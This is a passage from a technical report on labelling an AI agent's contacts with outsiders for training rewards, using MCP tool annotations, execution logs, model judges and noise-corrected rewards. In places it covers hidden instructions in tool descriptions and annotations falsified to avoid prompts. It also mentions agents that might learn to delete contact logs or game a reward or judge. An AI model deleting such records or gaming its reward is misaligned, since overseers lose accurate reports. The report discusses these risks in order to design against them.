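Checking several tools per server requires a larger sample than checking one, but it can take less work. If r is 0.3, one tool per server means getting 384 servers to run, while four per server means checking 730 tools on only about 183 servers. Since setting up a server often takes longer than testing another of its tools, two to four per server is probably a good compromise. The developer should also limit how many servers come from one publisher, or a fleet like pipeworx-io's could dominate the sample.

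If a check of n independent tools finds no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n, which is 2.3% for a group of 128.

The audit gives an error rate per tool, but the reward depends on errors per call. In the office log, create_event is one of five annotated tools and receives a tenth of the calls. Its wrong openWorldHint still causes all three of the combined rule's missed contacts. In a deployment where nobody schedules meetings, the same error would cause no missed contacts. The developer should weight the results by how often the agent calls each tool, and check the most-used tools individually even if the random sample leaves them out.

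The results also go out of date. Kraishan compared successive versions of 8,900 servers in the official registry and found that 51.1% had changed their advertised description, software packages or remote address. In 4.2% of cases, the server had kept its name but moved its remote address to a different host, which can change who receives the data. The registry doesn't store tool definitions, so the reviewers need to save the annotations they checked and the exact version of the code they read.

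## Why tool authors mislabel, and in which direction

An annotation can under-declare, making a tool look safer than it is, as when an email tool has `openWorldHint: false`, or over-declare, making a harmless tool look risky. When annotations are used to label contact with third parties, under-declaring mostly causes missed contacts (β) and over-declaring mostly causes false alarms (α).

Accuracy can hide how many contacts a mislabel causes a rule to miss. In the office log, the combined rule (open-world and not read-only) catches 13 of the 16 contacts with 80% accuracy. If send_email's author had wrongly set openWorldHint to false, the rule would catch 1 contact instead of 13, but its accuracy would fall only to 76%. If instead save_draft's author had wrongly set the field to true, accuracy would fall further, to 70%, but the rule would still catch all 13.

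The likely causes of error differ in direction and in how they spread:

| Cause | Usual direction | Tools likely to share the error |
|---|---|---|
| Template or library default | Either | Every tool built from it |
| Honest misreading | Either | One author's tools |
| Code changed after the declaration | Mostly under-declares | Tools under active development |
| Wish to avoid confirmation prompts | Under-declares | Tools that users call often |
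| Wish to pass a directory's review | Mostly over-declares | All of an author's tools, after a rejection |
| Deliberate deception | Under-declares | A few chosen tools |

Nobody appears to have measured how much each cause contributes, and most of the evidence consists of individual cases.

### Templates and library defaults

Blank fields overstate a tool's side effects, because the protocol's defaults are the worst case. Fields that software fills in can overstate or understate them. PraisonAI, a framework for building agents, has a function that guesses annotations from a tool's name. According to PraisonAI's documentation, the function treats "memory", "session", "config" and "local" as signs of a closed world, so a tool called session.create gets `openWorldHint: false`. That value is correct for a tool that opens a private workspace, but it understates the side effects of one that starts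 a video call and emails the participants.

A better method is to have someone describe each action first. StackOne, which sells connections between agents and business software, announced in *MCP Tool Annotations* (2026) that it now derives the hints for all its tools from a field listing each action's effects. A mistake in the conversion would still affect the whole catalogue, but one correction would fix it everywhere. Individual servers can have the same weakness on a smaller scale when their hints come from a shared constant, a lookup table or a list of tool names. The coding guide that Yao and colleagues used covers all three cases.

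Most authors who annotate their tools distinguish between them to some extent. In the census by Trofimov and Novikov, 76.7% of servers with several tools and at least one hint used more than one combination of values. But at the median server, the most common combination covered 79.4% of the tools. Many of the repeated values may be correct, but a filled-in field is only weak evidence that the author thought about that tool.

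### Honest misreadings

In the OpenAI forum post *Clarification needed on rejection feedback*, a developer whose app OpenAI had rejected described a typical mistake. The developer had declared a tool read-only even though it created a session on the developer's own server by sending a POST request, the web's usual method for submitting data. After the rejection, the developer planned to change readOnlyHint to false and leave destructiveHint and openWorldHint false.

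The correction makes the annotation more accurate but could make a contact label wrong. If the deployment counts the developer's company as part of the user's side, creating the session isn't contact. The not-read-only rule labelled it correctly before the correction but would mislabel it afterwards. The combined rule would give 0 both times, because the tool is closed-world.

In *Understanding the rejecting conditions on a ChatGPT App*, another developer, ManuelDario, got nearly the opposite advice about a similar tool, which creates or retrieves a checkout link or session with a payment provider. A forum helper recommended `readOnlyHint: true` because the tool neither created nor changed data, although ManuelDario had just written that it could create a session. The helper also recommended marking any tool that connects to an external service as open-world. Under OpenAI's current guidelines,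 such a connection does not by itself make a tool open-world.

Official examples can mislead tool authors too. A sample tool definition on Anthropic's help page *What is MCP?* has readOnlyHint next to the tool's name instead of inside the annotations object. If an author copied this placement, software that follows the protocol would treat the tool as unannotated.

### Code that changes after the declaration

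An annotation can be correct when its author writes it and become false when the code changes. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (Bharti, 2026) has the best data on how quickly public server records change, from 120 reconstructed snapshots of the official MCP registry between 30 April and 28 July 2026. Within 30 days, the registry record had changed for 11.9% of servers, and the description, a blurb of at most 100 characters, had changed for 3.3%.

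These changes were heavily concentrated. About three-quarters of the servers never changed in the whole period, while the busiest 5% accounted for 61% of all changes. This makes it easy to overestimate how fast a collection goes out of date. On the median day, 1.465% of records changed. If each day's changes fell on servers at random, the share changed after 30 days would be:

1 − (1 − 0.01465)³⁰ = 36%

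That is three times the measured share, because the same servers keep changing. Kraishan's 51.1% isn't comparable, because it covers only servers with more than one version, over their whole history in the registry.

Neither study observed annotations, and an author can change a server's code without touching its public record. *ProbeID* (2026) gets closer to the tools themselves by repeating the same calls over 77 days and comparing the results. It reports seven tools that drifted. Three changed once, through a package update, and then stayed the same. Services that run on someone else's computers followed no such pattern: some kept fluctuating, and others moved steadily away from their original behaviour. Fixing the package version prevents the first kind of change but not the second. (A different result doesn't necessarily mean a different side effect. One of the tracked tools reported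 current conditions, which vary anyway.)

Old declarations probably under-declare more often than they over-declare, because software tends to gain features. Among servers whose descriptions state how many tools they have, Bharti counted 248 increases in that number and 17 decreases. This is indirect evidence, since a new tool comes with its own annotations, but developers who add tools presumably also add features to existing ones.

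Rechecking the servers that have changed most in the past works poorly. When Bharti ranked servers by their past changes and selected the top 5%, the selection included only about 20% of the already-listed servers whose descriptions changed next. Few servers had any earlier description change to rank them by, and about half of the servers that changed their descriptions were new arrivals. Bharti recommends rechecking a description whenever its hash (a short digital fingerprint of the text) changes, and periodically sweeping the whole registry. A training pipeline can do the same with hashes of each tool's definition and code. For a hosted service whose code is private, the developer has to repeat test calls instead.

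### Prompts and deception

Tool authors have a reason to declare a tool read-only, since users dislike confirmation prompts. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Developer mode*, ChatGPT asks for confirmation of write actions by default and treats every tool without readOnlyHint as a write action. Yao and colleagues found that the code editor VS Code also skips its prompt for tools marked read-only.

OpenAI's Codex CLI, a coding agent, gives tool authors a more direct reason to set `openWorldHint: false`. Codex normally asks for approval before running a tool that can change something, but not if the tool's annotations mark it as both non-destructive and closed-world. An author could therefore avoid the prompt for a messaging tool by setting both hints to `false`. But only some products create this incentive. Of the 41 open-source applications and software kits that Yao and colleagues examined,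 32 had no approval step by default, so mislabeling a tool would gain its author nothing in those.

Authors do respond to confirmation prompts, sometimes by making their annotations more accurate. In *Quick Fix*, Taylor noticed that ChatGPT showed every tool on a server for the blogging site dev.to as a write tool, although the tools only fetched data. Taylor added `readOnlyHint: true` and `openWorldHint: true`, both of which appear correct. In *MCP Annotations Being Ignored*, a developer whose read-only tools still triggered prompts also tried setting `destructiveHint` and `openWorldHint` to false. This second developer was choosing values for their effect on the prompts, though neither case shows that an author lied.

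Stricter prompting could strengthen this incentive. Yao and colleagues estimate that prompting for every tool not marked safe would cut the share of destructive pairings that go unapproved from 60.7% to 5.4% across 25 applications. But users would also face prompts for 82.6% of the pairings with flagged tools that turned out not to be destructive, up from 32.5%. The estimate assumes that tool authors would not change their annotations, but many would have a new reason to. Training rewards could create a similar problem. If agents learned to avoid tools marked open-world, companies that want agents to use their tools would benefit from marking them closed.

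Deliberate deception is probably rarer than any of these causes, but a dishonest author can put the false value where it hides the most. Kraishan searched the source code of 14,353 servers for tool descriptions with hidden instructions to the model and found none, which puts the true share of such servers below about 0.03% if the scanner could detect every case. The scanner could not have detected disguised instructions, and it didn't look for false annotations. Developers who download servers from strangers should keep those servers off the real network during training.

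### How much platform review helps

OpenAI requires explicit values for three of the hints and checks them more than once. When an author submits a plugin, OpenAI imports the values from the server, and automated scans or human reviewers may examine them. After publication, OpenAI periodically fetches the tool definitions again and compares them with the published ones. A new tool stays unavailable until it passes automated checks, and an author can appeal if the checks flag an annotation wrongly.

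OpenAI's pages are inconsistent about whether tool authors must also justify their values in writing. Its plugin guidelines state that justifications are "no longer required", while its review requirements still explain what a justification should contain. The guidelines are probably current, because "no longer" only makes sense after the submission form began to require justifications, a change OpenAI announced in a forum post, *App Submission Flow Improvements Roundup*. The review page seems to have kept some older text. Dropping the requirement saves authors work, but it also removes a record that could have helped an auditor tell a considered value from a guess.

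The larger weakness is that OpenAI reviews a tool's definition, while the agent calls a live server. OpenAI keeps a copy of the definition but not of the server's code, and acknowledges that server changes "take effect before a scan can discover or approve them". Suppose a calendar tool is correctly marked closed-world, and its author then updates the server to email guests. If the author forgets to update openWorldHint, the definition stays the same and the next scan detects no change. If the author does update it, the old value stays live until the new definition passes the checks, even though the server is already sending emails. A pipeline that copied the published annotation in the meantime would record a false value that the author had already corrected.

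Review can also push authors to over-declare, particularly when they don't know what they did wrong. In replies to the forum post, developers complained that rejections didn't identify the faulty tool. One had received four rejections, waiting one to two weeks each time. After five rejections, ManuelDario set every tool to `openWorldHint: true`, still unsure what the problem was. Such values are safe for the author, but they give every tool on the server the same label. An OpenAI employee promised in the same thread to work on more informative rejections.

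Anthropic relies on an automatic scan for most of its directory. Connectors that pass appear with a "Community" label, and human reviewers test each tool only if Anthropic selects the connector for a "Verified" label. Tools run the same way under either label, so Claude can skip the prompt for a tool marked read-only even if no reviewer has tried it. According to Anthropic's help page, 30% of rejections were due to missing annotations, which suggests that review is good at getting authors to fill in the fields. Automatic checks are much less able to tell whether the values are correct, and neither company gives an error rate for its checks.

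### Lessons from web requests and privacy labels

Software has relied on developers' own declarations before. In May 2005 Google released Web Accelerator, a program that fetched linked pages in advance so they would open faster. It relied on a convention in HTTP, the standard for web requests, that a GET request only retrieves information. Ordinary links use GET, but many web applications broke the convention by using ordinary links for "delete". When a logged-in user opened a page with such links, the accelerator followed them and deleted the user's data. Customers of Backpack, an online organiser from 37signals, were among those who lost pages. JavaScript confirmation boxes didn't help, because the accelerator requested each link's address without running the script.

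The applications had misused GET for years, but this did little harm while people chose which links to click. A training reward would similarly use annotations for a purpose their authors didn't intend, and could expose errors that never mattered before. The two cases differ in two important ways. A careless web developer got the "safe" method by default, whereas a careless MCP author gets the cautious values. Users also noticed quickly when their pages disappeared, while a developer may not notice that a reward has failed to penalise an email.

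App stores provide better evidence on error rates. Apple has required developers to declare what data their apps collect since December 2020, and Google introduced a similar section for Android apps in 2022. Researchers have since audited both:

- Khandelwal, Nayak and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking Privacy Labels*, analysed Google's labels for 1.1 million apps. They found signs of both over- and under-reporting, and some labels that contradicted themselves.
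- Xiao, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Lalaine*, ran 5,102 iPhone apps, recorded what data the apps sent, inferred the purpose and compared the results with Apple's labels. Roughly two-thirds of the apps had at least one mismatch.
- Kollnig, Shuba and colleagues (2022), in *Goodbye Tracking?*, examined 1,759 iPhone apps, 22.2% of which had labels claiming that they collected no data. Of those apps, 68.6% contacted a known tracking company's domain the first time they ran.

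The last figure is the closest parallel to the error rate among tools marked closed-world, because it covers only apps whose developers had made the safest possible declaration. It measures false labels only roughly, since Apple's definition of collection excludes some data that an app sends but nobody keeps. Audits based on network traffic are also much better at finding under-declaration than over-declaration. One recording can prove that an app sends undeclared location data, but when a declared transmission never appears, the auditor may not have used the feature that triggers it.

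Interviews suggest that many of these errors are honest mistakes. In *Understanding Challenges for Developers to Create Accurate Privacy Nutrition Labels*, Li, Reiman and colleagues (2022) watched 12 iPhone developers fill in labels for their own apps. The developers both over-reported and under-reported data collection, partly because they misunderstood Apple's definitions and partly because they didn't know what data other companies' code in their apps collected.

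Tool annotations share several of these conditions. Tool authors describe their own software, the definitions are easy to misread, a reassuring value can be good for business, and the platform can't fully check the answers. But the app-store error rates probably don't carry over. A privacy label has more room for mistakes because it covers dozens of data types across a whole app, often including advertising code that the developer has never read, while a tool has four fields and usually much less code. Tool authors also have less reason to be careful, since few users ever see an annotation, whereas a wrong privacy label can embarrass a company in public. The 10% error rate suggested earlier for planning an audit of openWorldHint is still reasonable for a whole collection, but the app-store results give good reason to expect a higher rate among the tools marked closed.

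## Labelling contact from what the tool actually did

A developer who controls the environment where an agent practises can label contact from what each tool call did, instead of predicting it from the tool's annotations. The environment can record every message that leaves a tool and the address it reaches, and a program can compute each call's contact label from that record. These labels can avoid even the 12% of errors that no fixed label per tool could avoid in the office log. But the environment takes much more work to build than a lookup of annotations, and the method works fully only for tools whose inner workings the developer can observe.

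### From a call to a label

The procedure has five steps:

1. Before each run, load a fresh copy of the mailbox, calendar, files and staff directory, along with simulated mailboxes for outsiders.
2. Give every tool call a number, and attach that number to everything the call sets off, including effects that come later, such as a scheduled email.
3. Log each message with all its recipients and its delivery status, each network request with its destination and content, and each change to stored data or sharing permissions.
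4. Replace mailing lists and forwarding addresses with the people behind them, and look up each person in the list of the user's side.
5. Set C to 1 if a message or any non-public information reached someone who isn't on the list, and to 0 otherwise.

The record for one of the calendar calls in the office log, in which the agent reserved an hour to prepare for a client meeting, might look like this:

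```json
{
  "call": 57,
  "tool": "create_event",
  "arguments": {
    "title": "Prepare for client meeting",
    "guests": ["mira@client.example"]
  },
  "effects": [
    { "type": "state_change", "object": "event 212", "change": "created" },
    { "type": "message", "to": "mira@client.example", "status": "delivered" }
  ]
}
```

The agent asked only for an event. The message is the invitation that the calendar sent by itself, and since the client's address isn't on the internal list, C is 1. For the 30 calls to the email and calendar tools, the record compares with the combined rule (open-world and not read-only) as follows:

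| Calls | Number | Combined rule | Execution record |
|---|---|---|---|
| send_email, colleagues only | 8 | 1 (wrong) | 0 |
| send_email, at least one outsider | 12 | 1 | 1 |
| create_event, outside guest | 3 | 0 (wrong) | 1 |
| create_event, no outside guest | 7 | 0 | 0 |

The record gets all 30 right because it contains the recipients.

Web requests and shell commands need an extra step, because they count as contact only if they send something non-public. A developer can plant distinctive facts in the practice data, such as an account number that appears nowhere else, and search outgoing requests for them. In the office log, this would separate the spreadsheet upload from the nine harmless shell commands. A text search won't find a planted number the agent encoded or a secret it paraphrased, so a person will still have to read some requests.

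Gaps in the recipient list also cause errors. If the directory omits a contractor, every email to that contractor is wrongly labelled as third-party contact. The developer should keep the log where the agent's tools can't change it, because training might otherwise teach the agent to delete records of its contacts.

The record is enough to set C but not A, which records whether the user authorised the contact. Still, somebody has to judge authorisation for only 16 calls in the log instead of 100. In a practice environment, the developer writes the tasks and can often decide in advance what is authorised. *Task Success Is Not Enough* attaches a list of authorised writes to each task. A program extracts the agent's successful writes and flags any not on the list. If a task asks for a reply to a customer's complaint, the list contains one reply to the original sender. When a request is ambiguous,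 the list is empty and the agent should ask before writing anything.

People don't always agree with such lists. Three annotators judged whether 106 writes from these tasks were authorised, without seeing the program's verdicts. On 28 writes, there was no majority for yes or no. On the other 78, the majority agreed with the program 72 times. In all six disagreements, the program had flagged a write that the majority considered authorised, so a penalty based on the lists would probably be slightly too strict.

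### Why the final state isn't enough

Many test environments keep a simpler record. They save the state of every application before and after a run and compare the two. *CFAgentBench* (2026), which tests agents on construction finance, relies mainly on this comparison for about 90% of its tasks. It also lists forbidden changes, so an agent can't pass by making many changes that happen to include the right one. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) uses a similar comparison to find duplicate records and changes to unrelated objects in business software.

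Comparing states can detect contact if the state includes sent messages. *AutomationBench* (Shepard and Salimans, 2026) simulates 47 business applications and checks the "sent" folder to confirm that an email went out. It also fails an agent that sends the message to the whole company instead of only the intended recipient. Trial training runs in this environment exposed several ways for an agent to earn rewards without doing the task properly, and Shepard and Salimans used them to tighten the scoring.

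The comparison fails when an effect leaves no trace in the saved state. Suppose an agent invites a client to a meeting, notices the mistake and deletes the event. The user's calendar looks the same before and after, but the client has received an invitation and probably a cancellation. Saving the outsiders' mailboxes as well would reveal these messages, but not which call sent them. That matters if the reward penalises individual calls, but not if it only counts contacts over a whole run.

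*Task Success Is Not Enough* checks each write as it happens, which catches the deleted invitation. But its program ignores calls that only read, and a contact label that copied this rule would miss a web request with the user's social security number in the URL. The best approach is therefore to log messages and network requests as they occur, then check the log against the comparison of states.

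### Simulated tools

How much an execution record can contain depends on where the training tools come from. The most informative source is a server the developer wrote for the purpose. In *Synthesize and Reward*, Abdelaziz, Munawar and colleagues (2026) built 20 MCP servers with 343 tools for reinforcement learning at IBM. These include an email server and a calendar server with invitees, each with 17 tools. Every practice run has its own copy of the data, so one run's messages can't end up in another's inbox. The servers can also return to the same starting point for each run. The researchers replayed every synthetic conversation on a freshly reset server and discarded those in which more than 30% of calls failed.

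Their reward has no penalty for contact and uses no model as a judge. It mainly scores whether the agent made valid calls and how well they matched a reference solution. But a developer with servers like these could add a recipient check fairly easily, because the server's own code creates every message and invitation.

Writing servers by hand is slow, so some researchers generate them. *WEFT* (2026) builds MCP tool definitions from public documentation and business requirements, then has an AI agent work out how the tools share data and write the server code. The researchers test each server with ordinary and unusual calls, and compare its updates with the actual changes in the database or files. These tests can catch a calendar that fails to save an event, but not an effect that nobody thought to include. If the documentation doesn't mention that the calendar emails its guests, the generated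 version probably won't email them, and it will still pass the tests.

The same gap can affect a server written by hand. If the simulated calendar in the office log sent no invitations, the record would contain only 13 contacts. Those labels would be correct for the simulation, but the trained agent will work with a real calendar, which does send invitations. The record would miss 3 of the 16 contacts made with the real product, as many as the combined rule misses. Builders should therefore check notification behaviour against the real product first.

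*EnvFactory* (2026), which also generates environments for reinforcement learning, adds a simulated user. A language model sorts the tools into those the agent can use and those only the user can, because they need the user's direct authorisation or physical presence. This is sensible for realism, but if the model assigned send_email to the user, the agent could never send an unwanted email in training or learn not to.

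A language model can also simulate the tool. In *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, Plaut (2026) trained agents on ToolEmu, a set of 144 tasks in which one model writes each tool's output and another scores the finished run. This requires no server code, and Plaut found that the choice of simulating model made little difference to the scores as long as it was reasonably capable. But the simulation has no mailbox to inspect. The only record that an email arrived is text the simulating model wrote, which can contain the same kinds of mistakes as other model-written text.

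### Real servers

Real servers produce real effects, but those effects are harder to observe. Xu, Meza Soria and colleagues (2025), in *TOUCAN*, recorded 1.5 million runs on 495 real MCP servers, which others can use as training data. They started with about 2,800 servers and kept the 871 that were reachable over the internet and needed no third-party credentials. Tests of the individual tools removed many more. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that this selection may leave out widely used services such as Notion and GitHub. Mailboxes and company calendars also nearly always need an account, so the collection is probably weakest on tools that contact people.

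The record of such a run usually contains only the call and the server's response. A remote calendar server might return "event created" and then email the guests from its own computers, where the developer can't see the message. *Safe, Persistent, and Evolving Agent Harness for Understanding Partially Observable Worlds* (2026) includes a warning about this in a prompt for a reviewing model: "Thin feedback does not prove nothing else changed."

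*Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) ran into the same limit. The researchers audited every state-changing request in 5,825 runs on business platforms, but the audit covered what each agent had requested and what the platform had returned, not the resulting state. They also point out that one write can trigger a chain of further changes where a company has set up automatic rules. For example, using the same tool to create a support ticket might trigger an email to the customer at one company but not at another.

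Developers can't observe what happens inside a server that is available only remotely. In Afsar's two counts of the official MCP registry, the share of these servers rose from 42.6% on 14 July 2026 to 49.7% on 22 August, while the share that users can only install locally fell from 50.4% to 43.6%. Two counts don't establish a trend, but a developer who wants to run real servers in a sandbox already has to leave out the remote-only ones, which are about half of the registry.

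| Source of the tools | What the record contains | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Server written for training | Every effect the builder programmed | Effects of the real product that the builder left out |
| Generated server | The same, if the generated code is correct | Effects missing from the documentation |
| Language model playing the tool | The model's description of what happened | Any independent evidence of delivery |
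| Real server in a sandbox | Everything the server tries to send out | What an outside service would have done next |
| Real remote server | The call and the response | Everything the server does afterwards |

With a real remote server, a developer can recover some of the missing evidence by creating email accounts for invented outsiders and checking what arrives. This works only for messages sent to those accounts. Letting an agent use a live mail server during training is also risky, because it may write to real strangers thousands of times before it learns not to.

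Combining real and simulated tools is probably the best compromise. *MCP-Universe RL* (2026) describes using a framework in which the agent reaches its environment through MCP to train agents for software engineering, research and general tool use, changing only the task specification. With a similar set-up, a developer could use real servers for weather or maps and simulated ones for email and calendars.

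### Asking a model to read the call

A language model can label a call by reading the tool's description and the call's arguments, without any special environment. This adds little for send_email, because a short program can compare the addresses with the internal list using almost no compute and without misreading them. A model is more useful for free-form arguments, such as a shell command that uploads a file, and for deciding whether a web request contains anything non-public.

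A model that reads only the tool call has to infer its effects. It can label an invitation correctly if the guests are in the arguments and it predicts that the calendar will email them. But the call doesn't show a guest list stored in the calendar or whether a message will bounce.

None of the studies here measured how often a model and a person agree when labelling contact from the call alone. The closest figure comes from a study of whether agents stay within what their users authorised, *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026). Its judge, Claude Opus 5.5, matched a human on 97 of 100 runs. But the judge saw more than a single call. It read the whole run, the simulated services' own logs and the final state of the data, and it had a list of specific forbidden actions to look for. Agreement was also high partly because violations were uncommon. They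 occurred in 19.2% of all runs, so a judge that always answered "no" would be right on about 81% of them.

In one of the three disagreements, a user had asked the AI agent to send performance dates to a booking agent. The AI agent also sent the venue, city and ticket tier, with a short memo. The human considered the extra details unauthorised, while the judge treated them as useful context. They agreed on what had been sent and to whom, so they would have given the call the same value of C and disagreed only about A.

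Model judges seem to miss disclosures more often than they report ones that didn't happen. *CI-Work* (2026) studied agents that handle sensitive company information. Its judge matched the majority view of three people 88% of the time, about as often as two of those people agreed with each other. In 38 of its 43 errors, the judge missed sensitive information that the agent had used. If a contact judge erred in the same direction, its false-negative rate would be the main concern, and the agent would escape some penalties it should have received.

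Judges do better with narrow questions. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) compared three models' judgments with human labels on 200 samples from coding agents. Agreement was strong on specific checks, such as whether the agent had read a file, but weaker on whether it had followed its instructions throughout a long log, so it is better to ask a judge about one call at a time, with the relevant part of the execution record attached.

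Examples help too. *PrivacyAlign* (2026) found that every pair of judges agreed more often about privacy leaks after reading human annotations of the same scenario. The borderline cases in a labelling guide could likewise improve agreement about contact. The prompt, like the instructions for human labellers, should not say what the label is for.

Training against a judge also risks teaching the agent to satisfy that particular judge. To guard against this, Plaut used two judges, GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3 32B, and tested each trained agent with the judge that had not scored its training data. *CFAgentBench* goes further and never uses its judge's scores as a training reward.

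### Drafts that wait for approval

A model can also label each tool once instead of labelling every call. This takes less work, but one bad label then affects every call to that tool. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes a safety gate that checks, before an agent changes something, whether the change could be undone. The gate relies on a person, the curator, who describes each tool in a formal notation. One of the notation's five relations, external_side_effect, covers deliveries, outgoing messages and hand-offs to a human.

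When a new tool arrives, a language model can read its documentation and draft these descriptions. The prompt includes an instruction to treat the documentation as untrusted, in case it contains a sentence such as "the correct annotation is ...". The gate doesn't use a draft until the curator approves it. Kang and colleagues didn't study the approval step or use the drafting model in their experiments, so they provide no evidence on how accurate the drafts are or how many a curator would change.

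A training pipeline could apply the same rule to missing or doubtful annotations. A model would propose a value for openWorldHint, and the reward would not use it until a person had checked it. POLAR generally blocks a change if it finds no approved way to undo it, so an unapproved draft is usually only an inconvenience. A reward has no equally safe default, so until the value is checked, the pipeline should label calls to that tool using the execution record or a judge.

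Approval doesn't overcome the limits of a fixed label, as POLAR's results illustrate. The gate blocked 1,745 calls in the experiments, 833 of them because of an external side effect. In the simulated shop, these included returns and exchanges that customers may well have asked for. Average task scores there fell for five of the six models, plausibly because the gate blocked legitimate requests, according to Kang and colleagues.

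### Choosing a source, and what annotations are still for

| Source of the label | Cost | Coverage | Typical error | Includes recipients? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotation | Almost none per call, plus a review of each tool | Every call to an annotated tool | Gives emails to colleagues and strangers the same label | No |
| Model judge | One or more model calls per label | Any call with readable arguments | Overlooks disclosures and hidden effects | Only those named in the text it reads |
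| Execution record | High to build, low per call | All calls to simulated tools, but only requests and responses for remote ones | Omits effects that the simulation lacks, or relies on an outdated recipient list | Yes, including those the tool adds |
| Human | Highest per call | Small samples | Disagreement about authorisation | Yes, if the person has the execution record |

For an office assistant that practises on simulated email and calendar tools, C should come from the execution record. A can come from the task's list of authorised contacts, with a judge deciding the cases the list doesn't settle and people checking a sample of both. Annotations are too coarse to be the main source, but they can help to decide which tools need detailed logging and to find errors in the record.

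Instrumenting six tools is easy, but with several thousand, a developer has to prioritize. The developer can log messages and state changes for every tool that isn't marked read-only, and network requests for every tool marked open-world. Tools without annotations should get both kinds of logging. That leaves only tools marked both read-only and closed, such as read_mail, which the developer can spot-check. This plan is safer than logging only the tools marked open-world. In the office log, the narrower plan would leave out create_event, which its author wrongly marked closed, and so would miss all three invitations.

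This plan saves a lot of work in some collections. In Trofimov and Novikov's census, for example, the most common set of annotations marks a tool as both read-only and open-world. A network log is enough for these tools, as long as the annotations are true.

Once the logs exist, a program can compare them with the annotations. One message to an outsider usually disproves `openWorldHint: false`. If a fraction p of a tool's calls make contact, the chance of catching a false declaration within n independent calls is:

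1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For create_event, where p is 0.3, the chance that at least one call contacts an outsider is 83% after five calls and 97% after ten. A tool that contacts outsiders in only one call in 50 would need about 150 calls for a 95% chance. An agent can make that many calls during training, so the check adds little work, and it works best for the tools used most. When it flags a tool, a person should check the recipient list before blaming the tool's author, because a contractor missing from the directory would also trigger the flag.

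When a tool marked open-world never contacts anyone, that can be a sign that the simulation is missing something, though the label and the behavior don't contradict each other. If a real calendar server sets openWorldHint to true, but its simulated copy has sent no messages after hundreds of events with outside guests, whoever built the simulation probably left out the invitations.

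## Putting the label into a reward

The simplest way to use a contact label is to subtract a fixed penalty from the task score for every call labelled as contact:

R = T − λ × ΣL

Here R is the reward for a whole run, T is the task score, λ (lambda) is the penalty for each call labeled 1, and ΣL is the number of such calls in the run. If finishing the task earns one point and λ is 0.5, an agent that makes one such call and finishes the task gets a reward of 0.5. How badly the label's errors distort this reward depends on whether they are random or follow a pattern the agent can learn.

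### If the errors were random

Suppose the pipeline mislabelled calls purely by chance, giving a 1 to a share α of non-contacts and a 0 to a share β of contacts, whichever tool the agent used. The average label would then be:

E[L | C] = α + (1 − α − β) × C

On the office log, the combined rule (open-world and not read-only) has α = 20% and β = 19%, so its average label is 0.20 for a non-contact and 0.81 for a contact. On average, a contact therefore lowers the agent's reward by only 0.61λ more than a non-contact does, whereas an accurate label would make the difference λ. With λ = 0.5, the difference under the combined rule is about 0.31 points.

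Statisticians call the factor 1 − α − β Youden's index, or J. It is 1 for a perfect label, 0 for a label unrelated to the truth, and negative for a label negatively correlated with the truth.

A smaller penalty can change what the agent learns as well as how fast it learns. Suppose an unrequested message to a supplier would raise the agent's chance of finishing a task by 40 percentage points, adding 0.4 to its expected reward. A penalty of 0.5 would outweigh that gain, but an effective penalty of 0.31 would not.

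The first α in the formula acts as a penalty on every call. At λ = 0.5, each harmless call lowers the reward by 0.1 points on average, so a task that takes ten of them loses as many points as it gains. Many training methods compare several runs of the same task, and the penalty cancels out if those runs make the same number of calls. If one run makes 20 calls and another makes 10, the longer run loses an extra point, and the agent learns to take fewer steps.

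### Correcting for known error rates

A developer who knows α and β can restore the full penalty, on average, by replacing L with:

L′ = (L − α) / (1 − α − β)

Under the combined rule, a call labelled 1 counts as 1.31 contacts and a call labelled 0 counts as −0.33. If the errors are random, these values average 1 for real contacts and 0 for all other calls.

The idea comes from classification. *Learning with Noisy Labels* (Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, 2013) shows how to train a classifier when a random share of its labels are wrong. The method adjusts the measure of error that the classifier minimises so that its average matches what correct labels would give. The proof assumes that each label is wrong independently of the others, with a probability that depends only on the true class, and that the error rates for the two classes add up to less than 1.

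The correction makes the label noisier, because dividing by J multiplies its variance by 1/J², which is 2.7 for the combined rule and would be 100 if J were 0.1. *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards* (Wang, Liu and Li, 2018) brought the correction into reinforcement learning and proved that the corrected reward is always at least as variable as the true one. In its analysis, the experience an agent needs also grows by up to roughly 1/J². The paper suggests mixing the raw and corrected rewards when the noise is too great, which makes training steadier but adds some bias.

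GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a popular training method, makes several runs of each task, subtracts the group's average reward from each run's reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025) point out in *Noise-corrected GRPO* that this cancels any correction that only shifts and rescales the whole reward, so they either leave out the division or divide by an estimate of the standard deviation that the true rewards would have had.

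When the reward also contains a task score, the correction matters because it changes the balance between the task score and the label. Correcting the combined rule's label is the same as raising λ from 0.5 to 0.82 and adding 0.17 points to the reward for every call the agent makes.

El Mansouri and colleagues tested their method by training Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, on school maths problems while flipping the checker's verdicts at known rates. With an accurate checker, the model reached 74.3%:

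| Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | J | Accuracy without correction | Accuracy with correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 15% | 0.8 | 71.1% | 71.8% |
| 10% | 20% | 0.7 | 69.4% | 71.2% |
| 20% | 30% | 0.5 | 65.9% | 70.6% |
| 30% | 40% | 0.3 | 62.2% | 68.3% |
| 40% | 50% | 0.1 | 48.4% | 56.3% |

They also used two existing reward models as checkers and estimated the error rates from data. With these, the correction added 2 to 7 points on the same kind of problem. But the uncorrected runs may look worse than they would in normal use. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) note that the main experiments left out a standard limit on the size of each training update, and that restoring it raised the uncorrected score by about 6 points.

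A developer needs hand-labelled calls to estimate α and β. El Mansouri and colleagues' formula, which gives a worst-case guarantee, requires about 2,350 contacts and as many non-contacts to be 95% sure of estimating the combined rule's J to within 10%. An ordinary margin-of-error calculation gives a more realistic figure of about 320 of each, but that is still a lot of labelling for a correction that assumes random errors.

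### What experiments with imperfect checkers show

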